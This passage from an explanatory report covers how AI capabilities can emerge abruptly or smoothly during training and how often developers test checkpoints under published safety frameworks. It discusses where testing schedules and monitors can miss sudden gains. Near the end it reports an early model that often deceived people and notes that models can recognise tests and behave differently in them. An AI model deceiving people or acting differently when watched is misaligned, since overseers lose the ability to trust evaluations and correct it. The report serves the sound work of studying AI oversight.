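Training on short problems can get a model past the barrier, because finding the next change is the same skill at every length. Finding it is harder in long problems only because there are more wrong places to look. The table shows how the share of the model's attention on the right change depends on how strongly the model favours that change over each wrong one.

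| Preference for the right change | 5-step problem | 15-step problem | 500-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 14 to 1 | 78% | 50% | 3% |
| 499 to 1 | 99% | 97% | 50% |

Suppose a model starts to earn rewards on a problem once half its attention is on the right change. If the mixture contains 5-step and 15-step problems, the model reaches that point on the longer ones while it still makes mistakes on the shorter ones, so the shorter ones still provide a useful signal. If the mixture contains only 5-step and 500-step problems, the model has to give the right change 499 times as much weight as each of the others before it reaches that point on the longer ones. Long before then, it solves nearly all the short problems, so the signal from them becomes very weak. The reward on the long problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

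Huang and colleagues call the steady pattern a relay. In their theory, each problem length is a fixed multiple of the one before. A small multiple produces a relay, and a large one produces long plateaus that end in jumps. They proved that a small multiple greatly shortens the plateaus. However, their upper limit on the time each length takes to go from 1% to 99% reward is the same in both cases, so the theory doesn't show that a relay makes the individual jumps more gradual. The average reward over all lengths does become smoother, because it combines more, smaller jumps that follow one another closely.

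Huang and colleagues then trained two language models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, to multiply two numbers of equal length. When the smaller model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

Mixing lengths changed this. With every length from three to nine digits in the mixture, the model learned the lengths in order, each starting to improve soon after the one before, and eventually solved some of the longest problems. With only three, six and nine digits, the model plateaued for a long time after learning the shortest length, and its accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero. The full mixture contained a smaller share of nine-digit problems (a seventh instead of a third), so the improvement came from the intermediate lengths.

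The larger model showed a similar contrast between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one of 4, 10 and 18. The second mixture had wider gaps but also a much harder top level, so this comparison isolates the effect of the gaps less well.

These experiments varied difficulty only by length. A harder hacking problem may require rare knowledge or better planning, not just more steps of the same kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such cases.

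### Partial credit for unsolved problems

Some training sets contain no problem that the model can already solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created such a set from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen the solutions. In the main set of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepted only tapes containing a particular colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

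The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones. When every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

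After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The plateau lasted roughly 32 hours at their reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps. The partial credit made the ability learnable but didn't prevent the jump.

The plateau may have contained a measurable trend. Each training step used 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 puzzles), so even a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four successes per step. By pooling attempts from many steps, a developer could measure changes far below 1% without running extra tests. The published description doesn't show whether the rate climbed steadily during those 450 steps, only that it stayed under 1%.

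Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the plateau. First, they saved successful solutions and reused up to three of them when the same puzzle came up again. This made the jump come earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than with ordinary training. Reusing solutions may therefore have made the rise more gradual as well as earlier, which makes it one of the few candidates for real smoothing. Second, they showed the model which test cases it had failed and let it continue its answer. Combined with reuse, this also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

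Teaching related puzzles first can also help, but those puzzles have to exercise the right skill as well as being of the right difficulty. Practice on a more general kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the main set, whereas practice on puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers did not, even though they were about as difficult.

The same long wait and sudden rise appeared in a second set of Manufactoria puzzles, in a different model with 14 billion parameters, and in a task that required programs to simulate bouncing balls, where the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. Partial credit was not enough on a harder set of puzzles, where the partial score rose a little and levelled off while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. A monitor who treated that rise in the partial score as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

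### Parameter size, slow gradients and repeated data

Supervised training offers other ways to change the timing. Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to the overall size of a network's parameters. Many large settings fit the training examples, but the settings that also work on unseen examples tend to have a particular, smaller size. A network that starts too large fits its training data quickly and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If the decay has strength *γ*, the size falls as exp(−*γt*), so shrinking from *w*₀ to the right size *w*꜀ takes

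ln(*w*₀/*w*꜀)/*γ*

steps, in suitable units. Halving the decay doubles the wait, and experiments on modular addition followed this rule over about two orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues then started a modular-addition network with its weights at 0.8 times their usual size and held that size constant. Accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared. They did not measure whether the rise became more gradual. Their formula suggests that weaker weight decay might make it more gradual, because the weights would take proportionally longer to shrink. But the delay before the rise would lengthen by the same factor, so developers would have to train for much longer.

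In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) suspected that fast fluctuations in the gradient lead to memorisation and that its slow drift leads to generalisation. To strengthen the slow drift, they averaged the last 100 gradients, multiplied the average by five and added it to each new gradient.

On multiplication modulo 97, this change cut the time to reach 95% accuracy on unseen problems from 39,890 steps to 2,940. Applying it only after the network had fitted its training data cut the time to 1,920 steps. Combining the original version with weight decay made generalisation about 50 times faster than in the unmodified run. Using only the slow part of the gradient did not work.

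The method was designed to make sudden generalisation happen earlier, and no part of it is meant to make the change more gradual. If the rise in performance shortened in the same proportion as the delay before it, a rise that used to take 2,000 steps would take about 150 with the basic version. A team testing at fixed intervals would then be worse off, because fewer tests would fall during the rise.

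Repeating parts of the training data can also make a jump happen earlier. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a model has to focus on one or a few tokens in a long passage. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token hardly affects its answer. Then, as with the components of an induction head, learning to attend to the token and learning to use it strengthen each other until performance rises sharply.

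In their simplified mathematical model, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

*T*√*d*/*B*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *d* is the number of values that represent each token, and *B* is the number of times the relevant token appears. Showing the token four times instead of once cuts the wait to about a quarter. But the early growth rate is proportional to *B*/(*T*√*d*), so the same repetition makes the beginning of the rise steeper.

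A second kind of repetition makes one token unusually common across the whole training set. The simplified model learns to use that token first, which draws its attention to the right position and helps it learn the others. It leaves the plateau earlier, but in the long run it learns more slowly than it would with more varied data. This would spread the rise over more of training, though Zucchet and colleagues measured only the length of the plateau.

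They also trained small transformers to recall which items in a passage were paired. Repetition within a passage made the ability emerge up to about four times sooner, and repetition across the training set made it emerge about twice as soon. Too much repetition taught the models shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer in the passage, and accuracy on passages without repetition sometimes began to improve only late in training.

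### The case for learning in stages

Developers might prefer to keep abilities separate by teaching them one after another. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Four solved examples showed the model which task to perform.

In the staged version, 90% of the early training data came from one task, and the mixture shifted gradually to an even split. In the balanced version, the split was even throughout. All 100 staged runs learned both tasks, one after the other. Only 22 of the 100 balanced runs learned both tasks, and those runs learned them at the same time.

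The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one task while continuing to perform the other. The staged models did this with little interference, but for part of this training the balanced models often refused the task they were supposed to keep.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the attention heads in the second layer. In staged models, accuracy fell to 2% for copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% for copying the last. In balanced models, it fell to 52% and 43%, respectively. The staged models had largely separate circuits for the two tasks, while the balanced models relied on a shared one.

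A second experiment used invented biographies that either followed or broke certain rules, such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". One group of models saw a constant 40% of rule-breaking text, and the other saw a share that rose from 5% to 80%. After further training on rule-following text alone, both groups almost always followed the rules in ordinary samples of their writing. But when the researchers used prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models trained on the rising share broke it less often.

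Apart from any effect on forecasting, these results support staged learning because separate circuits should make it easier for developers to suppress a dangerous ability without damaging useful ones. Staged training also gave a more predictable outcome across random seeds, which matters to a developer who can afford only one large run. Bruijns and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

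Staged learning could conflict with the relay, in which problems of neighbouring difficulty improve together. Sharing a circuit helps when the problems are shorter and longer versions of the same task, but if the easier problems were harmless and the harder ones dangerous, suppressing the dangerous ability might also damage the harmless one.

### The costs of smoothing

None of these experiments tested whether smoothing helps a safety team detect or forecast a dangerous ability. The possible benefit is therefore an inference from the shape of the curves, and some of the drawbacks are easier to see.

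The most serious drawback is that smoothing may produce the ability the team is worried about. In the multiplication experiment, the mixture with small gaps led to some success on nine-digit numbers within 1,000 steps, while the mixture with large gaps led to none. To make gains in hacking smoother, developers would probably have to train the model on a graded series of hacking problems, since the Manufactoria results suggest that unrelated problems of similar difficulty would not work. Few safety teams would accept that in exchange for a smoother curve. Smoothing is easier to justify for general skills such as programming, which developers already want to teach.

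Deliberately leaving gaps in the difficulty of the training problems would not be a reliable safeguard either. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the model's attention keeps improving during a plateau while its reward on the harder problems stays near zero. A longer run could therefore end in the abrupt gain the team hoped to avoid.

Making an ability emerge earlier also leaves less time to prepare for it. A team can use a plateau to develop safeguards if it knows what may follow. If a new method shortens the plateau from 40,000 steps to 2,000 without making the rise more gradual, the team loses most of that time and gains no extra measurements during the rise.

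When a gain is spread over more of training, researchers can no longer compare the checkpoints on either side of a jump, which makes it harder to tell which internal change produced the improvement. This is harder still in a relay, because several related abilities grow at once.

A smoother score can also hide abrupt changes in the underlying mechanism. Suppose a model learns ten problem lengths in quick succession, each in a sudden jump. The average score rises by about ten percentage points at a time and looks like a steady climb. If only the longest problems are dangerous, the dangerous capability still appears suddenly, when the average is already near 90%. The team would need to plot each length separately to see this.

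Changing the training recipe to make gains smoother could invalidate alarms tuned on earlier runs, as a different learning rate did in Howe's experiments.

Researchers could test the net effect by training matched pairs of models, one with a smoothing method and one without, and asking forecasters who see only the checkpoints so far to predict when each model will cross a fixed threshold. Some of the runs should be unable to reach it, as in Howe's tests. Researchers should also record how capable each model eventually becomes, because better forecasts may not be worth it if the method makes the model more dangerous. Multiplication would be an easy place to start, since Huang and colleagues already tested their models every 25 steps at each number length.

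## How often do checkpoints have to be tested?

Developers have to test checkpoints often enough to detect a dangerous ability and respond before it becomes usable. The right interval depends mainly on how fast the ability grows and how long developers need to respond. Published schedules have mostly used increases in compute or calendar time instead, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets no interval for tests during training.

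### How spacing affects what testers see

If a capability rises over a time *W* and developers test at a longer interval *D*, the chance that a test falls within the rise is *W*/*D*, assuming the rise is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. For example, if the rise lasts 5% of a training run and developers test every 20%, there is a one in four chance that a test falls within it. Otherwise, the rise looks like a jump in the test results.

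A single test partway through the rise gives little basis for extrapolation. To be sure of getting three tests during the rise, developers have to space them no more than *W*/3 apart. For a five-day rise in a 100-day run, that means a test every 40 hours, or 60 in all. If each test takes three days, two will be running at once most of the time.

Widely spaced tests also delay the discovery of new abilities. With tests every 20 days, a model that gains an ability suddenly will have it for ten days on average, and for up to 20, before the next test begins. Gradual growth causes a similar problem, because a score that rises one percentage point a day can be 20 points higher at the next test.

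A precursor helps only if developers check for it often enough. To be certain of acting in time, they need

time between checks + reaction time < lead time

Suppose the precursor appears nine days before the ability, and the developers need four days to test the model and respond. They then have five days to find the precursor. If they check every 20 days, they have only a 25% chance of finding it in time. The lead times in Howe's experiments would therefore be of little use to a team that looked for the precursor only during occasional full tests. If checking for the precursor takes little work, the team could do it at every saved checkpoint instead.

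### Intervals measured in compute

Three leading developers initially based their testing intervals on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a sixfold one.

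This kind of rule can leave most of a run untested. The table shows a 100-day run that uses the same amount of compute every day and ends just before another test is due.

| Increase that triggers a test | Developer | Last test during the run | Share of the run's compute used after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI (2023) | Day 50 | 50% |
| Fourfold | Anthropic (2023) | Day 25 | 75% |
| Sixfold | Google DeepMind (2024) | Day 17 | 83% |

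Spacing tests by multiples of compute is still reasonable if abilities grow smoothly. In many of the trends in the section on forecasting, ability rises by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so developers would see similar gains from one test to the next. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive explained that the company tests at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve to avoid creating dangerous capabilities without knowing it.

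However, testing at equal multiples of compute puts the tests close together early in a run, when the model is weak, and far apart at the end, when it is most capable. It would also miss most short rises. If a capability rises while compute grows by 10%, the fourfold rule has only about a 7% chance of placing a test during the rise.

### Anthropic's first schedule

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous, and aimed for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute.

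Suppose a training run uses the same amount of compute each day, and a test on day 10 finds the model just short of the warning level. The next test is on day 40. If the buffer is accurate, the model will not become dangerous until day 60, so the developers have 20 days to finish testing and decide what to do, even if training continues.

This calculation depends on smooth emergence, because a sixfold buffer relies on a prediction of how much ability a given amount of compute will add. If the model went from below the warning level to a dangerous level between the tests on days 10 and 40, the developers would discover it too late, however carefully they ran them.

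One way to get an early warning was to make the tests easy to pass. When Anthropic tested whether a model could operate and spread on its own, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set the warning level at passing half of the tasks. It reasoned that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate considerably without much difficulty. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would pass a task about 65% of the time.

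Under the 2023 policy, if a test gave a warning and the stronger security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them before continuing. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to its parameters, consider deleting them, and revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. The policy suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every twofold increase.

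### From fixed intervals to risk reports

In a review of the policy's first year, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline and that the extra time had allowed better elicitation. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

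The review also found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not support a confident estimate. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, so its case for the buffer depended on smooth emergence. It acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

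Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the fourfold and six-month triggers but no longer specified a sixfold buffer, calling instead for informal forecasts of how a model would score at the next round of testing. Staff would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. If the model had reached neither trigger, the policy required no further tests, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order them.

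If full tests came exactly six months apart, one would fall within a 100-day training run only about 55% of the time. Testing also takes time, and Anthropic aimed to reach a decision within about a month of a trigger. In the 100-day run above, a trigger on day 25 would lead to a decision by about day 55. If training continued, the model would by then have used more than twice as much compute as the checkpoint being tested.

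The policy did allow closer attention near a threshold. If a model was just below one, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. If a model needed security measures that Anthropic could not provide, the company would monitor later models during pretraining and pause training on any that became equally capable.

Anthropic defined a fourfold increase in effective compute as the improvement in performance that four times as much training compute would have produced. It planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mixture of data from relevant fields, such as programming and science. Developers can follow this measure between full tests, but like the total loss, it might not show an abrupt gain in one narrow skill, which would then not trigger a test.

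Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and sets no compute-based testing interval. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. The report must always cover internal models that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

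These deadlines apply to models that people or other programs are already using, rather than to checkpoints in an unfinished training run. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, which could be well after the ability appeared. Anthropic may test checkpoints more often than this, but the policy does not set a required frequency.

A published report also covers a period that has already ended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

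Schedules tied to public release have become less informative since then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Training and internal use can continue during such a pause, so if a developer's only firm deadline for testing were a release, its most capable models could go untested for as long as the pause lasted.

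### Other developers and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their first frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version ties its tests mainly to planned releases and to internal agents that substantially advance what its systems can do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version sets "alert thresholds", meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's buffer and require a similar estimate of how much a model can improve between tests.

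GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at suitable trigger points during development. Developers can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, so they decide how far apart the tests are.

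That flexibility is useful because no single interval would suit every ability. But a developer could space its triggers widely and still comply, unless a regulator asked it to show that the gaps were short compared with how quickly its models could change.

### What tests on several checkpoints have shown

Developers sometimes publish results from several checkpoints in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes tests on six versions of the model, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the released model. Some versions did better on questions about chemical and biological weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic based its safety decision on the highest score any version reached.

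These results show that the final checkpoint need not be the most dangerous in every respect. Further training can improve one ability while weakening another, or teach the model to refuse questions that an earlier version would have answered. If someone stole an earlier checkpoint, tests of the released model could understate the risk. Using the highest score across checkpoints is a sensible precaution, although when tests are noisy, that score will tend to overstate what any one version can do.

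Comparing six versions cannot show whether the abilities emerged abruptly. All six had already been through pretraining and at least some fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show how an ability grew during pretraining. Showing that would require developers to publish scores from regularly spaced checkpoints, using the same tests and elicitation each time.

Testing an early version can also reveal a harmful tendency while there is still time to change it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model deceived people so often when deception served its goals that Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic judged that it had largely corrected the problem before releasing the final model.

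More recent system cards still concentrate on the finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports pre-release tests in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. It concludes that the model does not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable one. This comparison between finished models helps determine whether a release adds new risks, but it does not show how either model developed.

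### Why unfinished models are hard to test

Preparing a checkpoint for a test and analyzing the results often cost more than running the model. In 2023, Anthropic budgeted up to about $1,000 for each attempt at its autonomy tasks. With five example tasks and ten attempts at each, a full round would have cost at most about $50,000, very little next to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But somebody also had to train the checkpoint to use a computer, make sure it would not refuse, and read its attempts to find out why it failed.

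Anthropic suggested saving effort by running simple tests first. A checkpoint might answer a set of multiple-choice questions and be tested more thoroughly only if it scored high. This allows more frequent checks, but scores on the simple test have to rise before the dangerous ability appears. If a checkpoint could carry out part of an attack while still doing badly on the questions, staff would not run the thorough test that would have exposed that ability.

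Elicitation is especially difficult in the middle of a run. An unfinished model hasn't been through the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail a task even though it already has most of the knowledge needed. In its first policy, Anthropic therefore committed to fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them. It also warned that performance might not rise in step with compute partway through a run, and suggested adjusting task difficulty to allow for this.

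Safety training can hide an ability as well. A model that refuses to write malicious code gets the same score as one that cannot write it. Version 2.2 of the policy called for testing models without safety training, and for at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve tool use.

The more often a team tests checkpoints, the less time its staff have to draw out the model's full abilities in each test. A team with 60 days of testing time could run 20 three-day tests or four 15-day tests. The short tests would show more precisely when a score changed, while the long ones would give a better estimate of what the model could do. Anthropic's first-year review shows that weak elicitation is a real problem, since some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

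A change in elicitation can also look like a change in the model. Suppose a checkpoint scores 10% with simple prompts, and the next one scores 35% after the team improves its prompts and tools. The better prompts and tools might account for the entire 25-point increase. To find out, the team would have to test the earlier checkpoint with them too, which is possible only if it kept a copy.

Testing more often doesn't help once every checkpoint scores close to the maximum. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached this point by February 2026. The company based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the relevant threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than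 it would like. A survey can capture evidence that the tests miss, but its results would be hard to compare across dozens of checkpoints.

Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so a reassuring result may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

### Responding while training continues

A test result is useful during training only if the developers have decided how to respond to it. Barez and colleagues describe a general procedure with four steps:

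1. **Monitor** a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints, such as a test score or the strength of an internal mechanism.
2. **Define** an acceptable range in advance, along with the response if the quantity leaves it.
3. **Intervene** when that happens, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. **Re-evaluate** the model, both to confirm that the intervention worked and to make sure the ability does not come back as training continues.

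They found no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale. The closest example they describe tracks character traits rather than abilities during fine-tuning. In it, researchers identify a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. They can then measure how far fine-tuning moves the model in that direction, counteract the movement, and flag training examples likely to cause it.

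Returning to an earlier checkpoint is simplest after a jump. Suppose the developers test a model on days 40 and 60 of training, and only the second test finds a dangerous ability. If they kept a checkpoint every day, they can test the one from day 50, then the middle of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. At most five extra tests will locate the jump to within a day, as long as the ability does not disappear again after it first appears. If the run cost $2 million a day, going back to day 57 instead of day 40 would save $34 million of training.

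Dividing the interval in this way will also find where a gradual rise crossed a threshold, but returning to an earlier checkpoint achieves less. The checkpoint from the day before may have almost as much of the ability, and a little more training would take it over the threshold again. To remove most of the ability, the developers would have to return to a checkpoint from before the rise began and discard much more of the training run.

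In either case, the developers have to change something before they resume training, or the model will probably learn the ability again. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed text related to dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not learn the material, and later fine-tuning could not easily restore the ability. Nobody has shown whether such filtering remains effective and affordable for the largest models. Filtering is also difficult to apply partway through a run unless the developers know which data the ability comes from.

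Developers could instead control where an ability forms. In a technique called gradient routing, training on chosen subjects changes only certain parts of the network, which developers can later switch off. This does not make the model safe by itself, and developers have to choose the subjects before training on them, so it would not help with an ability nobody expected.

The last step matters because interventions can have side effects. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the remaining information. In the BERT experiments, blocking one grammatical mechanism led the model to learn a different one in a separate jump. Developers who repeated only the test that prompted the intervention could miss both kinds of problem.

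### Limiting growth between tests

Developers or governments could limit how much a model improves between tests instead of testing more often. If testing and responding take 30 days and the safety margin is 15 percentage points, a score that rises by no more than half a point a day stays within the margin.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft US law that would let the government restrict how fast AI capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would also include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits, though the speed limits are meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

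To enforce a limit on growth, regulators would need a measure of capability they could track between full tests. Broad averages are the easiest to track, but a single dangerous ability could jump while the average stayed within the limit. Limits on particular abilities would be more precise, but somebody would have to test those abilities often enough to notice when growth exceeded the limit.
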